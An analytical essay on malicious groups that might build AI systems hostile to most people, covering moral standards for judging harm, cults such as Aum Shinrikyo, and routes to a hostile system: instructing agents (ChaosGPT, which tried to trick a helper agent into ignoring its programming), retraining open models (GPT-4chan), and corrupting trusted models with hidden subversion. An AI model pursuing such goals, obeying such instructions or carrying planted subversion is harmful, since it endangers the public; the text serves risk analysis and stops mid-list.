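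This reply depends on a list of basic interests, and not everyone would write the same one. A believer who thinks that losing the faith means losing eternal life might consider an AI that spread atheism more dangerous than one that spread a disease. No neutral argument will persuade that person otherwise. But Gabriel thought that people disagreed fairly little about the core of human well-being and that most would include health, security, food and shelter. A short list like this leaves out some things that people care about intensely, but it includes the interests that a massacre harms.

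### An impartial standard

Whether the harm is justified is a harder matter, and here neither the builders nor their victims can simply decide for themselves. The case for an impartial standard runs:

1. Nobody's basic interests count for less because somebody else built the machine.
2. People hold different religious and moral views, and evidence and argument won't bring them all to the same one.
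3. A group that used powerful AI to impose its own view would be dominating the others, even if its view were correct.
4. So harm is justified only under principles that people on every side could fairly accept.

The second and third premises come from Gabriel, who drew on the political philosopher John Rawls. Gabriel described several ways to find such principles. One is to look for rules that people already accept for different reasons, and he thought human rights were the best candidate. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. If a cult of 1,000 wanted to kill everyone else, a person behind the veil would have about one chance in eight million of belonging to the cult. Nobody who wanted to live would therefore pick a rule that allowed the killing.

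A third way is to vote. Gabriel argued that a vote can give principles legitimacy, meaning that people have endorsed them and are bound by them in a way they otherwise wouldn't be. But he didn't think one country's approval was enough, and he rejected the idea that "whoever happens to govern a territory" gains the right to decide how AI is used. A government with overwhelming support at home could still use AI to oppress a minority or attack its neighbours.

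A sceptic can reply that somebody still has to choose and apply the principles, and that person will be on somebody's side. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* records the blunt objection that talk of what a superintelligence "should" do merely disguises the fact that whoever builds it wins. Research on current methods gives the sceptic some support. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that the people who rate a model's answers have a lot of unexamined freedom to decide which answer better fits the principles, and warns that the process can create a false sense of ethical compliance. Gabriel himself cited a survey of 84 AI ethics codes that shared words such as "fairness" but gave them different meanings. Companies and rich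 countries had written a disproportionate number of the codes.

These are strong objections to the claim that an impartial standard can settle every dispute, but weaker objections to the claim that it can settle some. Korinek and Balwit conceded that no voting system can reliably turn everyone's preferences into a complete ranking of all options, but a society can still agree that option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI that chose B when A was available would violate that shared preference. If A is leaving most people alive and B is killing them, the ranking is about as secure as any moral judgement can be. Disagreements over trade sanctions or a border war may have no such shared ranking.

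An omnicidal group will reject the first premise, and nothing in the argument would force it to change its mind. This rejection doesn't show that the premise is false, and everyone else still has a good reason to accept it.

### Terrorists who want to be careful

Yudkowsky tried to find advice that even terrorists would accept. He imagined a man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky then asked readers what a superintelligence should do, but said he would delete their names from their advice before reading it. A reader who can't say "give the world to me" has no reason to recommend giving it to Dennis, and the best general policy they can recommend is to ignore claims like his.

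Yudkowsky then returned to the al-Qaeda programmers. He thought real ones would fail at the technical stage, but for the sake of argument he imagined them brilliant enough to succeed. They keep all their ordinary beliefs and would still destroy Israel and the United States, but they also fear making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam.

One of them proposes an exercise in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and they must find advice that would stop even him from ruining the future. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says, but the others point out that he would never do it. He will follow their advice only if it is also what he would want them to do. So they can't tell him to consult only Muslims, any more than he can tell them to consult only Americans.

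Yudkowsky thought the terrorists would advise him not to trust his present self. They would tell him to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person he wished to be, and to have it do the same for everyone in the world. The terrorists would worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would ask the AI to look far enough ahead for everybody to see the truth of Islam, as they expect everybody would. Yudkowsky did not expect that, but the two sides could agree on the procedure because each thought it would lead to the right answer.

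He called the procedure coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on humanity's improved wishes where they agreed and leave people's options open where they didn't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of each. Almost nobody would want a machine to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent it. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should let them choose their own.

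The terrorists in the story accept all this because Yudkowsky gave them two unusual traits. They think they might be wrong about something important, and they want a rule that their enemies would obey too. A zealot without doubts sees no point in asking what a wiser version of himself would want, because he thinks he already knows. The second trait depends on the balance of power. A group that expects its enemies to build a superintelligence first has a strong reason to want a fair rule, while a group that is well ahead can get what it wants without such a rule.

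An omnicidal group has another reason to refuse to run the procedure. Al-Qaeda's programmers could hope that everyone would convert after enough reflection. People who want humanity dead would have to believe that humanity would agree with them after careful thought. A few might believe this, but the rest would expect the procedure to produce a result they oppose, so they would have no motive to run it.

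Yudkowsky didn't claim that the argument would convert such people. He proposed setting aside the projects run by Dennises and those without moral caution, then asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over, and said he didn't know. The advice with the names deleted gives Dennis no reason to stop, but it gives bystanders a reason to reject his idea of fairness whether or not they are his enemies. That helps answer the charge that "hostile" is only a label.

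Including everyone in the procedure is also risky if some of them are malicious. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, he accepted a further objection, from Thomas Cederborg, to a way of bargaining over the result in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everybody else to live in hell, all the other possible dictators would choose heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 from the random choice, which is slightly worse than nothing. The other 99% would therefore give the spiteful 1% control of all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell.

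Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from that starting point. A different starting point avoids this particular result, but the example shows that a procedure can count everyone equally and still give the most power to whoever most enjoys other people's suffering.

### Four disputed systems

A state's military AI is hostile to enemy soldiers even if the state's own government, generals and most voters approve of it. Neither country's approval settles the separate question of whether the harm is justified. Korinek and Balwit thought almost everyone in the world could agree on avoiding human extinction and on keeping humans involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. Expecting agreement on the second seems optimistic, since a state that expects to win by removing humans from those decisions may not agree.

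A reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) predicted that many governments would make "un-nice AIs on purpose", and found this no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist. The comparison is fair on the question of authority, because a government with no right to massacre people doesn't gain one by using a machine. It is less reassuring about the amount of harm, because a government that orders a massacre today needs soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse.

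A resistance movement makes the impartial standard harder to apply. For example, a regime might abolish elections and start killing a minority, which then builds an AI to cripple the regime's security forces. If legitimacy means recognition as a government, only the regime has it. If it means actual endorsement by the people, perhaps neither side has it. People behind a veil of ignorance, who might find themselves in the minority, would probably want to allow some armed resistance. So two versions of impartiality, respect for established authority and fair treatment, can support opposite sides.

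The system is hostile to the security forces in any case. If the movement sets out to kill them, the movement also counts as a malicious group. The definition depends on what a group is trying to do and leaves open whether its reason is good enough, which may seem unfair to rebels with a just cause. If the rebels' AI started killing civilians for belonging to the rulers' ethnic group, it would be hostile to those civilians too, and a just cause would not excuse it.

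In the company case, the builders hide whom the system serves. Suppose millions of people use an assistant that does their work well, but its owners have secretly trained it to put the owners' interests first in any conflict. Each customer thinks she is the operator. Korinek and Balwit treat the operator as a single party for simplicity, but acknowledge that different parties may create, run and control a system. Here the assistant is directly aligned with its owners and only appears to be aligned with its users.

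Secret loyalty doesn't by itself make the assistant hostile to anyone. If it nudges customers towards the company's own headphones, it is partial and dishonest, but it doesn't damage their basic interests. It becomes hostile to them if it would predictably help the owners cut off their medicine or overturn an election. Judging hostility by whether the affected people object has a weakness here, since they can't object to something they don't know about. It is more sensible to judge by whether they would object if they knew. Judging by the builders' views is even worse, because the successful deception would then count as evidence that the system was friendly.

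The last case is a cult whose members all want to die and who build an AI to help them. The builders are also the only people affected, and they approve, so the system is friendly by both of those standards. But it predictably kills them, so it is hostile to its own builders by the test of basic interests.

Yudkowsky used the example of Fred, who owns a genie, to discuss a similar problem. The genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. But he also thought that a person should normally accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the arguments and still disagrees, because people are too fond of running other people's lives in the name of helping them. He tried to reconcile these views by saying that genies and humans need different precautions.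 That doesn't help much with the AI systems of 2026, which lack both a genie's power and a friend's knowledge of the person.

It seems best to treat consent as affecting whether the help is wrong, not whether the system damages people's interests. Some cases will remain difficult, such as that of an adult with a painful terminal illness for whom death may not be a loss. Consent is less reliable in a cult than in that case, because members may be afraid of the leader or of one another, and some may be children. Even if every adult member agreed freely, they could agree only for themselves, so if the cult told its system to kill everyone else as well, the system would be hostile to people who had not agreed.

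## Which groups would want a hostile system, and what kind

The first premise of the argument is that some malicious groups want an AI system hostile to most people, but few violent groups do. A separatist army wants a country with people in it, and a gang of extortionists needs victims who can pay. Torres (2016) pointed out in *Agential Risks* that political terrorists want to change the world rather than destroy it, and that even suicide bombers usually die so that their own side can survive.

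Torres asked who would press a "doomsday button" if everybody had one. Someone who wanted human extinction would have to want both their own death and everyone else's. Torres found groups with one of these wishes but no notable group with both. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult that expected to board a spacecraft after death, killed themselves in 1997 but attacked nobody else. Torres also counted the Islamic State among movements that lean towards killing everyone. That stretches the category, because the group follows a prophecy in which a victorious Muslim army survives to conquer Constantinople.

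### Three ideologies that could justify ending humanity

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) identified three beliefs that could plausibly lead a group to try to end humanity or bring down civilisation.

They call the first cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world has to be destroyed before a better one can replace it. Their examples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate, and an American far-right group named the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord. Most people with such beliefs wait for God or aliens to destroy the world, but the dangerous ones think they have to start the destruction themselves.

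Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front describes humans as a "virus" and a "cancer". The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that if pressing a button would kill millions of people, he would sacrifice himself to press it. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society but not humanity. Not everyone who wants humans gone wants to kill them. Torres pointed out that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and coercion.

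The third belief, strong negative utilitarianism, is the view in moral philosophy that people should minimise suffering and give no comparable weight to increasing happiness. Since the dead don't suffer, painlessly ending all human life could count as kind. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" who reasons this way. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the view.

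On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, his purported manifesto identified him as a "promortalist", and he wanted to sterilise the planet of "the disease we call life". He had picked up a related ideology called efilism ("life" spelled backwards). The Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* traced the ideology to a man who had promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. So the belief has an audience, but this doesn't show that an organised group holds it.

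### Lone killers and groups

Kallenborn and Ackerman thought it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or personal belief. They were reassured by how difficult this would be, though a group could attempt it much more easily than one person. People often join violent movements because of relatives, lovers or excitement, but few would accept the death of everyone for such reasons. A group's members would need to share a belief that led them to want human extinction, and few beliefs do that.

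Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether a plot needs several people. Suppose one person in ten million wants everyone dead, or about 800 people worldwide. If a plot needed five people and they came together at random, the chance that all five wanted this would be (1/10,000,000)⁵, or one in 10³⁵. But plotters don't meet at random, because ideologies and the internet bring them together.

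The reassurance also depends on the job needing several people. If AI agents could do the accomplices' work, a lone person would no longer have to persuade anyone to join. The first premise covers only groups, but the other three apply equally to a lone builder.

### Longer lists of suspects

Torres sorted the agents who might deliberately cause a catastrophe into five kinds: superintelligent machines, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. People with private grievances, such as school shooters, are potentially the most numerous. Torres also considered programmers dangerous agents if they deliberately made a superintelligence hostile, even though the machine would do the killing.

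Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven possible makers of a malevolent AI: militaries, governments, corporations, would-be world rulers, hackers, doomsday cults, people seeking suicide by AI, psychopaths who want fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers worried about their funding. They thought it important to know how common attempts would be but gave no estimate. Only the doomsday cults are clearly both organised outside any government and intent on harming most people. The deniers want nearly the opposite, since they hope to show that nothing will go wrong.

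Some people might welcome a world in which AI replaced humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. It also quoted two leading AI researchers: Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was untroubled that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", and Richard Sutton, who said that "we should not resist succession". None of these remarks calls for killing anyone, and expecting AI to succeed humanity is very different from wanting people dead. But someone who sincerely welcomed being replaced might release a powerful system and refuse on principle to restrain it.

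Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about workers ruined by automation, people who come to believe their chatbots deserve freedom, and the roughly 3% of the population who are psychopaths or sociopaths. The last figure is a poor guide to the threat, because 3% of 8 billion is 240 million people, and hardly any of them ever attempt a massacre.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group with apocalyptic aims and the money to pursue them. Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded it in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. His prophecy changed over time, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a brief that draws on interviews with cult members, some of them in prison. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable but only they would survive it, and finally that they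 should hasten it.

The violence also grew in stages. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The next year cult members killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and then a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation probably triggered the cult's attempt to start the apocalypse, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes the first biological attack, that spring, as an attempt to punish the voters.

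By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and, by its own count, at least 30,000 in Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by American congressional staff, cites a Japanese government estimate that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. Members gave up their possessions. The cult also ran noodle shops and computer stores, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one community for agreeing to leave.

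Aum Shinrikyo's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members, including an organic chemist who was said to have joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university. Another leader, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence, but he handled public relations and the Russian branch. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Olson (1999) writes that most of the scientists and engineers were young and inexperienced.

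The leaders had little sense of which weapons were feasible. They bought land in Australia to look for uranium, tried to steal laser research, and sent members to Belgrade to study Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. They also planned to make up to 1,000 assault rifles.

Aum's biological programme was large but ineffective. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on a different cult, counts ten failed attempts by Aum. One Aum member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The later interviews suggest the cult probably never obtained strains capable of hurting anyone, although the Senate staff believed in 1995 that it had made working biological agents.

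Its nerve agent, sarin, did work. In June 1994 cult members released it in the city of Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who seemed likely to rule against Aum in a property case, and killed seven people. Prosecutors later said that Asahara had planned to produce 70 tons, but an accident shut the factory. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 12 or 13 people, depending on the account, and injuring thousands. Olson argued that the immediate purpose was to kill police officers and head off raids on the cult's buildings, rather than to end the world.

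Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, thought the two programmes needed different skills. In the Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that trained chemists can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The difference may be smaller than he suggested. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of debates about synthetic biology, cites scholars who find that all scientific work depends on practical know-how. The cult's wealth and graduates did not make up for the skills it lacked. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took this as evidence that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed.

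Aum's failures are only partly reassuring, because they were due in large part to incompetence, which a later group might avoid. The cult also kept trying, and for years nobody stopped it. In mid-1993, neighbours of its Tokyo headquarters lodged 118 complaints about foul smells in one day. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records that members had already refused to let inspectors in. Police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

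The case also weakens the argument that everybody in a group must share its aim. Roughly a dozen leaders carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the weapons factories, often without knowing what they were making. But the leaders still depended on people to carry out their plans. Olson reports that days before the sarin attack, a member who was supposed to prepare a toxin attack on the subway chose not to load the toxin. If a group gave that job to an AI agent, the public would lose this protection unless the agent also refused.

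Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because the few who wanted to have never come close to having the means. They put the immediate risk from a terrorist superintelligence at zero, since no superintelligence had ever existed, but they expected the risk to rise as soon as somebody invented one. They also warned that advances in AI could lower the barriers considerably, so their conclusion may not hold for long.

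They worried more about indirect routes. Terrorists with modest skills might sabotage a safety measure, for example by removing the safeguards from someone else's superintelligence. This would require the right timing and some technical knowledge. A government could also do the damage itself by hastily removing the safeguards from such a system to hunt down a terrorist group.

### Matching the goal to the system

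What a group wants determines what kind of system would be any use to it.

| The group's goal | What the system must spare | Must it take orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule a territory | The group's own people, and most of what it hopes to govern | Yes, all the time |
| Rule the world | Most people, as subjects | Yes, unless it shares the group's beliefs |
| Kill nearly everyone and start again | The chosen survivors and a habitable Earth | Yes, at least an order to stop |
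| Remove humans and save nature | Other species | Not if it reliably stops at humans |
| End all suffering | Nobody | No, but it must finish the job |
| Let AI inherit the Earth | The AI itself | No |

An insurgency that wants territory, such as Boko Haram in Nigeria, needs an obedient system. The system should give positive weight to the insurgents' own people and negative weight to enemy soldiers, and it should stop when its commanders make a truce. Such a system would be partial, hostile to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. It could be useful without extraordinary abilities.

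A group that wanted to rule the world would need a far more capable system. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagined a would-be dictator who releases a superintelligence in the belief that it shares the group's ideology. The dictator would still want humanity to survive a threat such as an asteroid, because a ruler needs people to rule. Anyone who relied on shared beliefs instead of orders to direct the system would have to be right that it held those beliefs.

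Groups that expect survivors have the requirements that are hardest to meet. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed a weapon that would leave the planet habitable. A hostile AI built for such a group would have to kill almost everyone and then leave the rest alone indefinitely. If it had even a 1% chance each month of turning on the survivors, their chance of lasting ten years would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

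A group that wanted everyone dead, including its own members, wouldn't need its AI to be obedient or limited. It wouldn't even need a malicious system, since a powerful indifferent one like the paperclip maximiser would do. Unfortunately, this means the worst goal is the easiest to specify. But the system would have to be far more capable than anything an insurgency needs, and anyone able to build it could probably also give it a more precise goal.

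Few real ideologies would be satisfied by just any hostile system. A paperclip maximiser would horrify the Gaia Liberation Front, because it would turn forests as well as people into paperclips. A strong negative utilitarian would fear a system that stopped before killing everyone and left the survivors in misery. Followers of Kaczynski would have to rely on the industrial society they hate, since a large AI system needs chip factories and power stations. Some might accept relying on it one last time, while others would probably use explosives instead.

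The first premise is therefore plausible in a weak form. Many groups could use a system hostile to their enemies, but very few would want one hostile to most people. RISE and Aum, the closest historical examples, wanted mass death by whatever means they could find. A similar group today would choose AI only if it seemed more promising than the alternatives.

### Mistake or malice

Yudkowsky was estimating likelihood when he said that anyone who destroyed the world would probably do so by mistake. Yampolskiy's reasons for calling deliberate design the most dangerous route were about severity, so the two views don't necessarily conflict. Yampolskiy and Pistono likewise write that intentionally harmful systems "could be a much more serious problem for humanity" than bugs and design mistakes.

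Yampolskiy ranks spontaneous rebellion low in likelihood, but his table can't support a ranking by likelihood or by damage. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes that the table is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how probable or damaging that path is.

Both men could be right. Suppose 1,000 careless projects each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while two malicious projects each have a 10% chance. Each malicious project is a hundred times as dangerous as a careless one. Yet the careless projects would cause one catastrophe on average (1,000 × 0.001) and the malicious ones only 0.2 (2 × 0.1), so a catastrophe would more likely come from a mistake. If deliberate catastrophes were on average five times as destructive, the expected harm from the two sources would be equal. The real numbers are unknown,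 and malicious projects would account for more of the expected harm if AI made them more common or more competent.

Torres agreed with Yudkowsky that accidents are more likely than attacks, because far more people could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose. Professional laboratories have accidentally contaminated samples with dangerous viruses, and hobbyists would presumably do worse. Torres also described a case involving both malice and accident, in which a doomsday cult accidentally releases a pathogen before its chosen day. A malicious group's AI project could go wrong in the same way, through a mistake that would not have happened if the group had not intended harm.

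## Ways of making a hostile system

A group that wants a hostile AI system could get one in several ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest. It could give a harmful goal to an agent that somebody else made, retrain an open-weight model, corrupt a system that other people build and trust, or train a capable model from scratch. The work could range from typing a paragraph of instructions to running a data centre for months.

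| | Skill | Money | What might expose the group | Capability of the result | Where the hostility lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruct an agent** | Ordinary computer skills | A subscription, or less | The company running the model can read the requests | Same as the agent | In the instructions |
| **Retrain an open-weight model** | Some machine learning | Modest | Little, until it uses the model in public | About the same as the original | In the weights |
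| **Corrupt a trusted system** | Low for a crude attempt, expert for a good one | Varies in the same way | Data filters, audits, colleagues | As high as the best systems | In the weights, perhaps dormant |
| **Train from nothing** | A large expert team | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Chip orders, power supply, staff | Probably well behind the leaders | Nowhere, until the group adds it |

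Some armed groups use ordinary chatbots to write propaganda. This doesn't count as building a hostile system in any of these senses, because the chatbot has no harmful goal that it keeps pursuing after it answers.

### Giving a harmful goal to a ready-made agent

On 30 March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, free software that turned a language model into an agent. About a week later, one of its users set up an agent called ChaosGPT. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and to keep running until it had finished.

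ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers who liked such weapons. It also started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT's only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

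The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that the agent planned to gain power by manipulating people, but only within the law. The user accessed the underlying model, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official service, and nobody had retrained it. Someone else used Auto-GPT to make ChefGPT, which invented recipes, so the goal of destroying humanity was just a few lines of text given to a model that tended to stay within the law. Deleting those lines would have removed the goal, and OpenAI could also have ended the experiment by closing the account.

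The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They still saw it as a warning because none of these limitations looked permanent.

### What agents of 2026 can do that ChaosGPT could not

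The planning gap has narrowed most visibly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

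When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the best models could handle tasks that took a person about 30 seconds, according to AI Directory. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they could finish tasks that take about a working week. The increase from 30 seconds to 40 hours is 4,800-fold, or about 12 doublings in four years. That is one doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal gives as the current pace.

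The recent figures are rough. Cotra (2026) described a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to test it on. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this much too cautious. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "getting harder to measure".

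A plot also requires many tasks to succeed in a row. Suppose it consists of ten week-long tasks and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With three independent tries at each task, the chance of completing a given task rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%.

Real agents would gain less from retrying. When METR tested an agent running GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails at one essential task, repeating it won't help. A failed break-in might also alert the victim, so the plotters may not get a second try.

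The kind of task matters as much as its length. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. In the November tests METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). "Destroy humanity" is very far from a self-contained task. Someone has to judge which steps would help, and progress may be invisible for months.

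In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that even the week-long figure is misleading. Naam compared estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI's performance on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap applied to a 40-hour task, the real equivalent would be little more than an hour. A terrorist plot is probably at least as messy as a software company's research, so the gap is a good reason not to treat the benchmark as a forecast of what a malicious agent could do.

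Breaking into a computer network, however, is much closer to the tasks in METR's tests, because the agent can tell whether it has got in. A current agent given ChaosGPT's goal would probably still produce a lot of aimless activity, but one given a narrow goal, such as disabling one hospital's records, might be hostile to that hospital's patients. An agent built this way could become dangerous to particular people well before it was dangerous to humanity.

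Instructing an agent is easy, but with a closed model it isn't secret. An open-weight model avoids this problem but is less capable than the best closed models. The group would still have to get past any refusals the developer trained into it, which is one reason to alter the model itself.

### Retraining an open-weight model

Researchers who study terrorism made extremist language models before any extremist group is known to have done so. In 2019 Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, collected four sets of extremist writings and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that the models picked up the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly and wrote text consistent with it. The researchers had no direct way to score ideology, so they used indirect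 measures.

A year later the same centre found that GPT-3 could produce extremist text from a suitable example, without the retraining that had been needed in 2019. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, when given part of a thread from a fascist forum, the model could continue it with convincing replies from several points of view. It could also produce coherent extremist text in Russian from English descriptions. Retraining has probably remained unnecessary as models have improved, so a group that wants only propaganda has little reason to do it.

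In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, made the best-known extremist model, GPT-4chan, as a prank, using material that anyone could download. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he started with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with about six billion weights. He then trained it on three and a half years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. *Automated Trolling* puts the public archive he used at more than 134 million posts.

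Kilcher then ran bots using the model on the same board without telling its users. The Gradient reported that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The 24-hour figure works out to about one post every six seconds, and users soon realized from the pace that they were dealing with a bot. Kilcher published the model and the code for running it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported more than 1,400 downloads.

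GPT-4chan shows that one competent person with free materials can train an existing model to imitate an abusive forum. It is weaker evidence that such models are dangerous. The model imitated people who were already posting on the board and had no goal beyond writing the next post, so it was vile but not clearly hostile. Its skill also came from the original model. More training on forum posts could improve its imitation, but would not make a small model good at chemistry or planning.

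frzr-labs' newer *Yotsuba* applies the same idea to Qwen 2.5, a stronger and more recent open-weight model, using over two million threads from the same board. Its makers offer access only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials they can check. This limits the spread of their copy, but somebody else could still train another open model on another archive.

Chatbots that play extremist characters can look like models trained to be hostile, even when nobody has retrained them. The Osama bin Laden chatbot that Hall described would also supply a cake recipe, which suggests it was a general-purpose model instructed to play a character. A platform can stop such a chatbot by deleting the character's instructions, which leaves a harmless model behind. When the hostility is in the weights, every copy of the file carries it, and reading the file doesn't reveal it because the file contains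 only numbers.

Retraining can also give a system a harmful goal that has nothing to do with ideology. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on an AI system that designed medicines and had been penalised for proposing poisons. Researchers rewarded it for toxicity instead, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons, including the known nerve agent VX. The experiment closely resembles Yampolskiy's example of the cancer-curing system that becomes harmful when one sign is changed.

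The experiment is the best evidence that a small change of goal can make a useful skill harmful. But the 40,000 molecules existed only as computer designs, and the people who changed the goal were professionals who already had the system. Aum Shinrikyo knew how to make sarin and still needed chemists, a factory and people to release it. Retraining a system could help a group with designs, but it wouldn't provide the staff or the factory.

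The resulting model may not behave as the group wants, either. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A group would need to test its model as carefully as any company does, and few malicious groups have people who know how. Keeping the work secret is easier, because a group can do all of it on its own or rented computers. Outsiders may notice nothing until the group uses the model in public, as happened with Kilcher's bots, which drew attention by posting too fast.

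### Corrupting a system that others trust

A group that can't build a powerful system might try to influence one that a company is building. If it succeeded, the company would pay for the chips and the staff, and millions of customers would install the compromised system themselves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario in which foreign spies corrupt a popular programming agent so that it adds subtle security holes to American software. The spies weaken banks, power companies and government offices at once by attacking a single model.

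They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion comes in three forms:

- A **systematic bias** tilts all of a model's answers towards one side. Testers can find it fairly easily by asking the model many political questions.
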